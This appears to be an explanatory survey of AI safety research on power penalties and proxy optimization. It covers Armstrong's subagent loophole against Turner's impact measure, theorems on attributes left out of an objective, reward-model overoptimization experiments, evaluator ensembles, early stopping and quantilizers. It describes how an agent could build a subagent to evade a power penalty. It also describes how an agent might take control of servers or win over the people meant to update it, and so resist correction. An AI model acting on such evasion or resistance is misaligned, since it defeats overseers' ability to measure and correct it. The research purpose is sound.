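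An agent with a fixed goal in a stable world normally has no reason to limit its own options. It can always ignore an option it doesn't need, so having more options never hurts it. A power penalty lowers the agent's score for having options, so the agent may sacrifice reward to get rid of some. Armstrong later showed in another gridworld that such an agent would give up a little reward to restrict its own later choices. People also limit their future choices for good reasons, so a ban on all self-restriction would rule out some harmless plans.

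The same idea defeats Turner's most important repair, measuring the agent's ability at its own task. Armstrong explained how in a message to Turner. Suppose the agent needs ten turns to build a subagent that will pursue the task. If the agent finishes on time, the subagent restrains it for one turn and then starts work. If the agent pauses during construction and finishes a turn late, the subagent starts work immediately. The work begins on the same turn either way, so continuing to build does not improve the agent's prospects compared with pausing, leaving no increase to penalize.

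Turner argued that holding the agent back at its own task would defeat the purpose. A commenter replied that the subagent could make all the agent's actions equally useless and then pursue the task itself. The reply seems right as long as the agent is rewarded whichever machine does the work, as it is with the blue button. Turner's argument would be stronger if the agent were rewarded only for what it did itself, though even then the subagent could carry the agent to the button.

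### Replies and later proposals

Several people doubted that the agent could build the subagent without being penalized. One commenter argued that designers do not need to define a subagent. They only need to compare the world after the agent builds it with the world in which the agent never did, and that comparison will include any effects the subagent has during the imagined wait.

Armstrong, in *Stuart_Armstrong comments on Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, accepted that the penalty for building a subagent would not be lower than the penalty for doing nothing forever. But designers want the agent to do something, so they will set the penalty's weight low enough to allow action. At that weight, building the subagent might incur a smaller penalty, or earn more reward, than any safe way of doing the task. He also replied that looking ahead through a period of waiting does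 not fix the problem. This is true for a measure of the agent's own abilities, because the subagent can leave those unchanged while it affects much else.

The same commenter noticed that the agent might benefit from building a subagent even if it were not seeking extra power. If it built one and then stood still, it would avoid the repeated penalties for ordinary actions such as steering.

In a more general reply, Turner called the idea that a measure needs detailed rules about responsibility a red herring, and said there was already evidence that simple measures work in complex environments. He presumably meant his SafeLife experiments, but the agents there searched too little to find anything like Armstrong's construction. Armstrong does not seem to have answered this reply directly. Turner did agree with him about the underlying difficulty, and described the agent's ability to make its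 measured power diverge from its actual power as the main open problem in the field.

Other readers suggested new baselines. One suggestion was to compare each state with the previous one. Armstrong answered that this would give misleading results for rewards that change with time, and would not stop the agent from building a subagent. Another suggestion was to replace doing nothing with a random action, so that the agent could not eliminate the penalty by standing still. Its proposer later concluded that this would not help much, because an agent with many possible actions could arrange for most of them to have the same effect on the subagent.

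Returning to the fixed baseline would help, but it would bring back the problem of an agent that rescues a vase from the conveyor belt and then puts it back. Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher who helped develop relative reachability, later suggested giving the reward only while the task remains done. An agent would then lose reward by putting the vase back. This makes the fixed baseline more practical, although a penalty on gains in one agent's abilities would still mostly fail under it.

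Armstrong said he hoped the method could be repaired to work for superintelligent systems, but he expected that it could not. He noted that Turner had a record of answering objections, but that he had his own record of breaking impact measures. He was also somewhat surprised that the half of the method that penalizes losses had survived.

Armstrong's examples prove that the loophole exists, but they do not show how easily an AI system would find it. The mazes have one auxiliary goal, all the necessary parts and an agent that can predict everything its subagent will do. With thousands of goals, the subagent would have to keep every one of the agent's scores close to the baseline. Armstrong replies that a capable agent would also have many more actions to choose from, and that a human had already found several solutions. The agent would not have to bring the penalty to zero, only below the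 penalty for doing the task another way.

Later designs can make the loophole less important without closing it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* bases its version of Turner's penalty on the agent's beliefs about the world. An agent that got around this penalty would still have to satisfy the higher-ranked objectives, such as obedience to shutdown. But if those objectives also applied only to the first agent, that agent could defer to people and leave its own off-switch alone while a machine it had built did neither.

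## A theorem about attributes left out of an objective

Armstrong's mazes show how an agent could get around one particular penalty. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) proved a more general result in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. Under certain assumptions, if an objective leaves out part of what its designers value, an agent that fully optimizes the objective pushes everything omitted down to its lowest possible level. The paper is not specifically about power penalties, and the theorem applies to a penalty only where gaining power helps the agent with something its objective rewards.

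### Why omitted attributes fall

In the model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute has a minimum value. The person has a robot that can change the world, but the person cannot tell it about every attribute, so the robot's objective increases with some attributes and leaves out the rest.

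Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell write the true value of a state s as U(s) and its resource cost as C(s), and a state is possible only if C(s) is at most zero. They assume that U and C both rise whenever any attribute rises. The robot gradually moves the world through possible states until its score is as high as it can get.

According to Theorem 1, if this process settles at a particular state, every attribute missing from the objective is at its floor there. The proof is short:

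1. Suppose that one of the missing attributes is still above its floor.
2. Lowering it slightly frees some resources and leaves the robot's score unchanged.
3. Spending those resources on an attribute that the objective includes raises the score.
4. The score was therefore not yet as high as it could get, so the process had not finished.

The harm may come late. In one illustration, a company cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of its user community, but its recommendation system optimizes only the first two. Total value rises at first, levels off and then drops below where it started. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that optimizing any other pair of attributes eventually had the same result.

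### Restraint as an attribute

The model applies to a power penalty if the attributes are the agent's performance on its task and its restraint in each channel of influence. An agent with little restraint in money, for example, earns and borrows as much as it can. A penalty on measured power rewards restraint in the channels it covers, so the objective leaves out restraint in the other channels. Theorem 1 implies that a strong optimizer will give up all restraint in an unmeasured channel if doing so always yields more of something the objective rewards.

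The model assumes this trade-off by making C rise with every attribute. A NeurIPS reviewer of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) warned in published comments that such assumptions are "doing a lot of work" and that a hurried reader could think the result more general than it is.

Suppose an agent's task is to sort a library's catalogue. Influence over the town council would not help it sort any faster. Giving up restraint towards the council therefore frees nothing for the task, so the second step of the proof fails and the theorem gives no reason to expect the agent to lobby councillors. Lobbying would also take computing time that the agent could use for sorting, so optimization pushes it towards more restraint. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) explains that economists call two tasks complements when effort on one makes effort on the other easier.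 Restraint and the task can be complements. For instance, an adviser that never asks its clients for favours may keep more clients.

The trade-off can also end, because Theorem 1 requires an objective that always rises with more of what it mentions, and a finished catalogue cannot become more finished. But designers who reward the agent for being certain that the catalogue is correct might give it a reason to seek more computers to check its work again. Turner's results on power-seeking suggest that power is useful for a wide range of goals, so the trade-off is probably common. Designers would have to find out whether it holds for a particular task and channel.

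### Four attributes and a budget of 64

A small example shows how much an omission costs. It extends a two-attribute example from the philosopher Sven Neth, which appears in Neth (2026), *Against Proxy Optimization*. The attributes are the task and restraint in three channels, and the resource constraint is

2^task + 2^restraint₁ + 2^restraint₂ + 2^restraint₃ ≤ 64

Each extra unit of an attribute doubles what that attribute uses. True value is the sum of the four attributes, and it is highest, at 16, when each is 4.

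The agent maximizes the sum of the attributes that its objective measures. This is the penalized objective with λ = 1, since rewarding restraint is the same as penalizing power. If the objective measures only the task and each attribute has a floor of 0, restraint falls to 0 in all three channels. Each channel still uses 1 unit of the budget, because 2⁰ = 1, which leaves 61 units for the task. The task and true value both reach about 5.9.

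| What the objective measures | True value with a floor of 0 | True value with a floor of −10 |
|---|---|---|
| The task only | 5.9 | −24.0 |
| The task and one channel | 9.9 | −10.0 |
| The task and two channels | 13.2 | 3.2 |
| The task and all three channels | 16.0 | 16.0 |

With a floor of 0, measuring each additional channel helps, and measuring two of the three achieves over 80% of the best possible value. With a floor of −10, the agent can do much more damage through an unmeasured channel, and leaving one out lowers the value by 12.8 out of 16. Measuring more channels still helps at every step, but designers who have covered most of them cannot conclude that they have removed most of the danger.

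A heavier penalty on the measured channels does not make up for leaving one out. If the objective measures two of the three channels and the designers double the weight on both, the agent becomes more restrained in those two and does less of its task, but its restraint in the third stays at its floor. With a floor of 0, true value falls from 13.2 to 13.0.

### How bad it can get

Theorem 1 does not establish that the final state is bad. For example, when the floor is 0 and two channels are measured, the agent abandons the third channel completely but still produces a fairly good result. Theorem 2 gives the condition under which the loss can be arbitrarily large.

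The condition is that, for any level of value, the set of states that are possible with the available resources and worth at least that much is compact, meaning that it includes its own boundary and does not stretch to infinity in any direction. So if someone pushes the world far enough in any direction, it either requires more resources than are available or becomes worth less than the chosen level. The set is defined without the floors.

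Theorem 2 states that the condition holds exactly when every incomplete objective has the following property. For any level of true value, however low, full optimization eventually brings true value to that level or below if the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough.

To see why compactness leads to this, consider the set of feasible states worth at least the chosen level. Because this set is compact, one of its states has the highest score on the robot's objective. From that state, the robot can lower an omitted attribute and use the freed resources to raise a measured one, which increases its score. No state in the set scores higher, so the new state must lie outside it and be worth less than the chosen level. A robot that keeps raising its score therefore has to leave the set.

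The four-attribute example meets the condition. With two channels measured and a floor of −100, true value ends at about −87. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that, roughly speaking, diminishing returns are enough if the attributes contribute separately to value and to resource use. Each further unit of resources spent on an attribute then adds less value, and eventually almost none.

Neth gives a simple case that fails the condition. The constraint is x + y ≤ 5, true value is x + 2y, and the objective measures only y. For each unit of x the agent gives up, it can gain a unit of y, which is worth twice as much. If x is restraint in some channel and y is performance on the task, the designers would want the agent to give up as much restraint as it could, so an agent that ignores the channel does exactly what they want.

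### Neth's two balance conditions

Neth argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong as an account of when optimizing a proxy does harm.

It is too weak because the loss in Theorem 2 depends on a low floor, and the floor may not be low. Suppose all four attributes in the example start at 3, for a true value of 12. With a floor of 0 and two channels measured, optimization raises true value to 13.2. The designers end up better off than when they started, even though compactness holds and the agent has given up all restraint in one channel.

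The compactness assumption is too strong because it excludes any measure of value that has a lower limit. With such a measure, every feasible state is worth at least the limit, and the set of feasible states is unbounded. But optimizing the wrong thing can still do harm when value has a lower limit. Neth shows this by passing true value through an S-shaped curve that squeezes it between 0 and 1. Compactness then fails, but the agent behaves as before and still will not choose the best state.

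In place of compactness, Neth proposes two conditions about what the objective omits:

- Minimal Balance: in every state with the highest possible true value, at least one omitted attribute is above its floor.
- Actual Balance: some omitted attribute is above its floor at the start, and every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the start.

Combined with Theorem 1, Minimal Balance implies that full optimization misses the best outcome, and Actual Balance implies that full optimization leaves people worse off than if the agent had never begun. The example meets Minimal Balance whichever channel the designers leave out, since the best state has restraint of 4 on every channel. If the starting state is worth 12 and one channel is unmeasured, the example meets Actual Balance when the floor is −10, because no state with that channel at its floor is worth more than 3.2.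 It fails Actual Balance when the floor is 0, because a state worth 13.2 is then available. In both cases, Actual Balance correctly predicts whether the designers lose.

Actual Balance also suits power because it needs only a ranking of states from better to worse. Neth proves that changing the scale makes no difference as long as the order stays the same. Power has no natural unit, so designers may be able to say that one situation is worse than another but not by how much. For each channel they cannot measure, they could ask whether an agent with no restraint there would be worse than no agent. The answer is probably yes for copying itself onto other people's computers and no for choosing which meeting room to book.

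That condition guarantees harm when it holds, but harm can also occur without it when several small omissions do harm together. Suppose the floor is 0, the starting state is worth 12 and the objective omits two channels. If only one channel fell to its floor, a state worth 13.2 would still be available, so Actual Balance fails. But the agent lets both fall, and true value drops to 9.9.

### How far the optimization goes

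All these results describe where optimization ends, but Neth acknowledges that they don't show how quickly it gets there. Estimating the speed would require assumptions about the path the agent takes.

The four-attribute example suggests that the path can matter a great deal. With two channels measured, lowering restraint in the third from 0 to −10 raises the agent's score by only 0.07, because restraint at 0 uses just 1 of the 64 units. True value falls from 13.2 to 3.2, so the agent does nearly all of the damage for almost no gain. If the agent stopped once giving up another unit of restraint raised its score by less than 0.01, it would stop at −2, and true value would be 11.2.

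A modest penalty on searching or acting could therefore prevent most of the loss here, as it did for the weaker evader when the channels added up. Without that penalty, a strong optimizer would keep optimizing to gain the last 0.07. This is one reason researchers have experimented with stopping optimization early.

A slight concern for the omitted channel would help too. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) adapts Holmström and Milgrom's model of workers with several tasks to AI agents. It assumes that an agent's behaviour reflects partly what its evaluators measure and partly what its designers want. Such an agent still puts too little effort into the things its evaluators miss, but it puts some effort into each of them if the first bit of effort there is productive enough.

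In the example, giving the third channel a weight of 0.1, against 1 for the other attributes, keeps restraint there at about 1. True value is then 14.1 with either floor, compared with 3.2 if the objective omits the channel and the floor is −10. Including every attribute, even at a low weight, can be better than measuring fewer of them accurately. Suppose the designers measure the task and one channel properly, and can either give the other two channels a weight of 0.1 each or measure one fully and ignore the other. With a floor of −10, the first choice yields a true value of 12.8 and the second 3.2. With a floor of 0, the two are nearly equal, at 12.8 and 13.2.

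These figures depend on the shape of the constraint, under which keeping the last units of restraint means giving up almost nothing else. If every unit of restraint required the same sacrifice, a small weight might have no effect.

### Counting everything at the wrong rate

An objective can include every attribute and still go wrong by trading them off badly. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study objectives that rise with everything people value but may weight those things differently than people do. An agent optimizing such an objective always ends on the Pareto frontier, the set of states where no attribute can be improved without reducing another. This gives some protection, since the agent will not waste anything. But Cross and colleagues prove that, when the possible states are bounded, every point on the frontier is optimal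 under some objective of this kind, so if people consider one of those points terrible, there is an objective that leads the agent there.

In the paper's example, an agent runs a restaurant and cares about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. With some weightings of these two goals, it spends everything on cheap ingredients and lets satisfaction fall to zero.

The same can happen when a penalty covers every channel but is too small. If the four-attribute objective gives each channel a weight of 0.01 and the floor is 0, restraint falls to the floor in all three channels. True value is then 5.9, the same as if the designers had measured only the task. With a weight of 1, it would be 16. Cross and colleagues show only that such objectives exist, and they note that it is unknown how likely training is to produce one.

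Covering every channel may become harder as agents gain tools. Wang and Huang argue that each pair of tools that work together creates at least one new thing to evaluate, such as whether the agent passes the output of one correctly to the other. If every pair interacts, ten tools give at least 55 things to evaluate and a hundred give at least 5,050. Evaluators who can manage three checks per tool would cover at most 55% of them with ten tools and 6% with a hundred. Pairs of tools can also create new channels of influence. For example, an agent that can write software and make payments could rent a server and run a program on it.

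The percentage covered doesn't reliably indicate the danger, though, because many unchecked combinations may be harmless. The argument also depends on each thing needing its own check, but Turner's gridworld tests suggest that a general measure can sometimes detect effects that nobody listed.

### Changing the measure over time

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The first is to have the robot hold every omitted attribute constant, so that a higher score always means higher true value. That would require control over things the designers may not know about, and it can have strange results. In an example from the reviewer comments NeurIPS published, the objective omits the height of a growing tree, so the robot would have to keep cutting the tree to hold its height constant.

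The second remedy is to change the objective as the robot works. At regular intervals the person checks the state of the world, then gives the robot a new objective, leaves the old one in place or switches the robot off. Without further assumptions, the safest policy is to switch it off immediately, because it might destroy a huge amount of something its objective leaves out for a tiny gain. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot is efficient, meaning that it changes the world no more than its gains require.

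The person then needs to know each attribute's sensitivity, which is how much true value rises for each extra unit of resources spent on it. If the objective includes the most sensitive attributes, an efficient robot improves the world as long as it stays close to where it started. The person has to update the objective before the robot moves too far, because other attributes may become more sensitive as it moves.

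Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a stronger result for the two remedies combined. In each round, the objective includes only the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the robot holds the others constant. Repeating this leads to the best possible state, under further assumptions about the shapes of U and C.

In the four-attribute example, suppose the task starts at 5 and restraint in the three channels at 4, 3 and 3, for a total of 15. The task is the least sensitive attribute because it already uses half the budget. In the first round, the objective covers the task and the second channel, so the agent does slightly less of the task and shows more restraint in that channel, which raises true value to 15.6. A round on the task and the third channel raises it to 15.9, and a round on the second and third channels raises it to about 15.98. Each round's objective covers only two attributes,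 but a fixed objective covering two attributes would have ended with a true value of 9.9, even with a floor of 0.

The difficulty is that to calculate sensitivities, the person needs to know the true value of each state and the cost of each attribute. Neth objects that people use proxies because they cannot measure everything that matters, and that anyone who could would hardly need a proxy. The objection is strongest for channels that nobody can measure. Rotation could still be useful where measurement is possible but expensive. A company might not be able to afford to monitor an agent's finances, contacts and computer access constantly, but could examine them in turn. The agent would then have to hold the others steady while they were not being examined.

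Neth suggests a less demanding version called "chill optimization", in which people only need to know whether things are getting better or worse. They let the agent work on the best objective they have, stop it when true value starts to fall, and try to write a better objective. This does not guarantee that they reach the best state, or even one better than where they started. It can also fail if the harm appears late or if people blame the agent for a decline that has another cause. Influence is especially likely to cause late harm, since an agent can build it up for a long time before using it.

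Some evidence suggests that updating works in practice. Companies commonly train language models to score well with a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers people will prefer. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) found that when developers retrain the reward model on new human feedback between rounds of training, the language model generally exploits the reward model's quirks less from one round to the next. However, these were controlled tests on a benchmark, and the language model had no way to interfere with the retraining.

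Marklund and colleagues' information bound applies to objectives fixed in advance, and they also think continually updating the objective is promising. An agent could ask its designers about outcomes it was unsure of, and they could correct it as they watched it act. The researchers leave open under what conditions this would prevent a catastrophe.

Every version of the remedy assumes that the agent lets people change its objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell state this requirement, and the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, calls it crucial. A recommendation system is no harder to correct after it has neglected the diversity of its content, but an agent that has abandoned restraint in an unmeasured channel of power may control the servers it runs on, or have the loyalty of the people whose job is to update it, by the time people try to change its objective.

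## Experiments that vary how hard a proxy is optimized

The theorem on omitted attributes describes where optimization ends, but not how soon the harm begins. Researchers can study the timing by optimizing a proxy a little at a time and checking how well the true goal is met after each step. Their experiments use proxies for answer quality or for the reward in a small simulated world, and none uses a measure of power.

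General patterns may carry over to power penalties, such as which kinds of error make a proxy fail as the search gets stronger and whether combining several proxies helps. The exact thresholds probably don't carry over, partly because an agent that gains power could interfere with the measurement.

### Reward models in 2022

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied what happens when developers optimize a language model's answers against a reward model's predictions of human preferences. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they replaced people with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They used the gold model to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, then used 90% of these labels to train the proxies, which were smaller reward models with 3 million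 to 3 billion parameters.

The experiments optimized against the proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is selected, so a larger n means a more thorough search. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself so that its answers score higher on the proxy.

In both cases they measured how far the answers had moved from the original model's by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if every answer is as likely as before and grows as the probabilities change. For best-of-n sampling it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 when n is 1,000 and 10 when n is 60,000. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that these curves fitted the gold score well:

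best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

The gold score starts at zero, rises at a rate that depends mainly on α, and then falls because of the β term, while the proxy's own score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

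Under that formula, the gold score peaks at d = α ÷ (2β). If α is 1 and β is 0.2, to use invented numbers, the peak is at d = 2.5, which means choosing among about 1,400 answers, and the gold score there is 1.25. If a better proxy halves β, the peak moves to d = 5 and the gold score there doubles to 2.5, but reaching it takes about 200 billion answers. A moderate improvement in the proxy can therefore move the peak far beyond the number of answers that developers would generate for this kind of search.

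Larger proxies had a lower β in the experiments, so the decline came later. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion because its answers were better to begin with. But the two models' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gaps between their proxy and gold scores were nearly the same. A more capable model therefore does not automatically optimize the proxy more strongly. However, Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes. They warned that neither model was capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and that their curves might break down for models that could.

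They also warned against using KL divergence to compare different methods, since reinforcement learning reached a much higher KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement. A small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal at a low KL divergence. This is a serious limitation for power, because an agent that does its usual work and adds one command to copy itself to another computer might stay well within a KL limit.

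### More data and newer models

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, reproduced the rise and fall with openly available models. More recent work has extended it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much search a given amount of preference data can support. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and judged up to 300,000 pairs of answers, from which proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned. For each proxy they searched over as many as 8,192 answers and recorded the highest gold score. According to their theory, the improvement over the original model is roughly proportional to

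√(the smaller of log M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence. More search helps as long as K is below about log M. Past that point the data sets the limit, and further search is useless or harmful.

By this formula, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the largest possible improvement by only about 40%. The bounds Aouad and colleagues prove also imply that searching usefully over ten times as many answers requires roughly ten to a hundred times as many comparisons. The formula fitted the experiments closely, but for the smallest proxy, a version with log M instead of the square root of log M fitted almost as well. The theory also assumes that answer quality follows a bell curve.

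These studies still treat one model's judgments as the truth. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) avoids this by using school mathematics problems, which have correct answers. A language model earned reward when it judged its own solutions favourably. Its accuracy improved at first, but with longer training the reward kept rising while accuracy fell.

A proxy can look good in an ordinary test and still fail under optimization. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), which studies reward models that write out a verdict instead of giving a number, notes that earlier evaluations already distinguish a reward model's accuracy on a fixed test from the performance of a system optimized against it. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) gives an example in which three reward models each chose among up to 405 answers. The standard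 reward model gave its own choices the highest scores, but a separate gold model scored those choices lowest and preferred the choices of a redesigned reward model.

### Rare errors and common ones

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) found that whether more optimization ruins a proxy depends on how often the proxy makes extreme errors. Their model assumes that the error is independent of the goal, an assumption Majka and El-Mhamdi dropped when they later extended it.

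If the goal and the error both follow bell curves, the goal keeps improving, as described earlier. If the goal has an upper limit and the error follows an exponential distribution, in which large errors are somewhat more common, the goal improves up to a point and then stays level. If the error follows a power law, extreme errors are more common still, and the goal rises and then falls back to the level of an option chosen at random, because by then optimizing the proxy selects only for error.

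Besides the benign effect, Majka and El-Mhamdi distinguish a weak effect, where the goal stays below its maximum, and a strong effect, where the goal falls to its minimum.

An invented example shows all three. A search scores n plans and picks the one with the highest score. The plans' true values follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One measure adds a bell-curve error to every plan's score, with half the variance of the true values. The other measure is exact for 999 plans in 1,000 but overrates the remaining one so much that, if the search finds any overrated plans, it picks the one with the largest error. The overrated plans are either no different from the rest in true value or harmful, with a true value of −10. The table gives the expected true value of the chosen plan.

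| Plans searched | Small errors on every plan | Rare huge errors on average plans | Rare huge errors on harmful plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.6 | 1.2 | −5.1 |
| 10,000 | 3.1 | 0.0 | −10.0 |

Designers who compared the two measures by searching ten plans would choose the measure with rare, huge errors, because it does better in a search that small even if the plans it overrates are harmful. They would discover their mistake only with a much larger search.

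A high correlation between proxy and goal gives less protection than it seems to. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that when errors are heavy-tailed and the correlation is 0.9, selecting more strictly than the top 49% of options can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99 the limit is the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995.

They also simulated a recommendation system whose designers underestimate how much people's tastes will shift towards whatever the system shows them. Across 100,000 versions of the system, the designers' measure had a correlation of 0.8 with true satisfaction. The version with the highest measured score had a true satisfaction of 986, while the highest true satisfaction of any version was 56,539.

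It matters which plans extreme errors affect, as well as how often they occur. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example of the strong effect, large errors go with low values of the goal, and making the tail of the error thinner causes the goal to fall faster. The rule about tails would suggest the opposite.

### What kind of error is a missing channel?

When a power penalty counts a channel at the wrong rate, the error is usually small or moderate. The discount for UHF television stations, for instance, could hide at most half of an owner's reach. An error like that leaves the designers somewhat worse off at every level of optimization, but it doesn't cause a sudden collapse.

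A channel that the penalty misses entirely is more like the last column of the table. Most plans don't use it, so their measured power is accurate. A plan that does use it can have a lot of actual power but a measured power near zero, as Armstrong's subagent does. Such a plan also scores well because the extra power helps with the task. The largest errors therefore tend to occur in the plans the designers most wanted to exclude, and this dependence is why Majka and El-Mhamdi's example is so bad.

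Other missing channels, such as the choice of meeting rooms, can only ever produce small errors, because nobody could gain much through them.

How rare the bad plans are depends on how the agent comes up with plans. If it draws them at random from what people normally do, it may need thousands of draws to find one that uses the missing channel. An agent that builds a plan step by step, keeping whatever raises its score, could find one much sooner. Counting the plans it has looked at would then underestimate how hard it searched.

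### Several reward models at once

One way to make a proxy richer is to combine several reward models into an ensemble. If the models make different mistakes, an answer that scores too high on one may not score too high on the others.

Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data with different random starting points. In some tests, they reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between human judges. They combined the five scores by taking the average, the lowest, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement among the models. When the labels were noisy, the gold score in best-of-n searches of up to 12,500 answers eventually declined under the plain average but not under the other two, more cautious rules. All three rules ended with scores well above that of a typical single reward model, by up to about 75%.

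In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced the decline but prevented it only when combined with a small penalty on KL divergence. Without an ensemble, preventing the decline required a penalty twenty times as large, which noticeably reduced performance. Limiting the search therefore worked better with a richer proxy than it did alone.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less hopeful conclusion using human preference data. They trained five language models from scratch and built five reward models from each. All 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when two reward models built on different language models each chose the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time.

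That diversity helped on a summarization task. A larger reward model scored the answers chosen with a typical single reward model above the original model's answers 85.3% of the time. An ensemble of five reward models built on the same language model raised the figure to 87.3%, and an ensemble of five built on different language models raised it to 90%.

The ensembles failed where all their members had the same error. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a model to be helpful, about half its answers turned into lists, although only about 8% of the answers people preferred in the training data were lists. Training for summary quality doubled the length of summaries, while training for factual accuracy made them shorter and led them to omit numbers, which is an easy way to avoid stating anything false. Every member gave these changes higher scores. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward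 models tend to score borderline cases differently but can extrapolate in the same wrong direction when answers are unlike anything in their training data.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* had a similar result on mathematics problems. Replacing the single evaluator with a group of models made the reward less erratic, but accuracy still collapsed late in training.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show how quickly shared errors reduce the value of extra judges. If J judges are equally accurate and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, they are worth only

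J ÷ (1 + (J − 1) × ρ)

independent judges. In one test, four judges were worth about 1.5. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56, and at that correlation no number of judges would ever be worth more than 1.8.

Comparing the judges with one another doesn't reveal an error they all share. If they all overrate an answer by 2 points, their scores are the same as if the answer really were 2 points better. The judges may therefore agree closely even when they are all wrong. Afrin and Shihab prove that judges' scores alone cannot identify a shared error of this kind, so finding it requires outside evidence, such as a verified answer.

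Five judges also scored 32 answers to each of a set of mathematics problems. Choosing the answer with the highest average score gave a correct answer 10% of the time, about 3 percentage points more than a single judge did on average. At least one of the 32 answers was correct for about 37% of the problems, so the panel often missed a correct answer. More elaborate ways of combining the scores did no better than the plain average. The model writing the answers was very weak, so these figures are a poor guide to how stronger systems would do.

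For power penalties, this suggests that a richer measure should use different kinds of evidence. Five measures based on bank records and server logs would all miss the power an agent gets from favours it is owed. Asking the people who deal with the agent what they owe it would probably help more than adding a sixth measure based on the same records.

### Stopping before the decline

Designers can also keep the proxy they have and optimize it less. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues tested this in small simulated worlds, including grids and branching trees. They made each proxy by mixing the true reward with a second, randomly chosen reward, and then optimized it to different degrees. In 19.3% of their experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as they optimized the proxy harder.

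They explain the decline geometrically. All the ways an agent can behave form a shape with flat faces, and each reward corresponds to a direction in which the agent tries to move. At first the agent moves straight in the proxy's direction, which also improves the true reward if the two directions are less than 90 degrees apart. When the agent reaches a face, it has to slide along it, still gaining as much proxy reward as it can. This may reduce the true reward, and the agent changes direction again at each new face.

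The safe stopping point depends on the angle θ between the proxy reward and the true reward. As optimization continues, the agent gains less proxy reward for each unit of change in its behaviour. Karwowski and colleagues stop when this gain falls below sin θ times the gain from moving straight in the proxy's direction. If θ is 30 degrees, the agent stops when the gain has fallen to half of that maximum. With a better proxy, where θ is 10 degrees, it can continue until the gain falls to about 17% of the maximum.

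This rule prevented the decline in all their experiments, and they prove that it always will if the true angle is no larger than the designers assume. If the angle is larger, the result can be as bad as with no early stopping.

The rule also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops as soon as any reward within the assumed angle would begin to fall, even if the true one would still improve. In about four fifths of the experiments the true reward never declined, so much of this loss came from stopping when there was no decline to prevent.

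Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can locate the point of decline in advance for general-purpose AI systems, so developers need a principled limit on optimization. Karwowski and colleagues need only an upper bound on the angle, not the exact point, and they suggest estimating that bound from expert judgments of the true reward. This could work if the proxy is slightly wrong about many things. It would be much less reliable if the proxy omits a channel of influence, because experts who judge a sample of ordinary plans may never see one that uses that channel.

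### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, a design that limits the search without requiring an estimate of how wrong the proxy is. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, introduces it with the example of a system whose task is to win money on the stock market. If the system simply maximizes its winnings, it has no reason to avoid causing a crash.

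A quantilizer starts with a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a person doing the same job might take. It ranks them by the proxy and picks at random from the best fraction q, with common actions still more likely than rare ones. It behaves like the person when q is 100% and becomes a maximizer as q approaches zero.

The proof that this limits harm takes three steps:

1. Suppose an action makes up a share p of ordinary behaviour.
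2. If the action is in the best fraction q, its share of that group is at most p ÷ q. Otherwise the quantilizer never picks it. Either way, its probability is at most p ÷ q.
3. Multiplying each action's probability by the harm it does, and adding up, gives an expected harm of at most 1 ÷ q times that of ordinary behaviour, as long as no action counts as having negative harm.

With q at 1%, expected harm is therefore at most 100 times that of ordinary behaviour. The proof does not use the proxy, so the bound also covers harm caused in ways nobody has thought of. Few people build a second machine to evade a limit on their own power, so a quantilizer based on human behaviour would seldom choose to build Armstrong's subagent, even though doing so would score very well.

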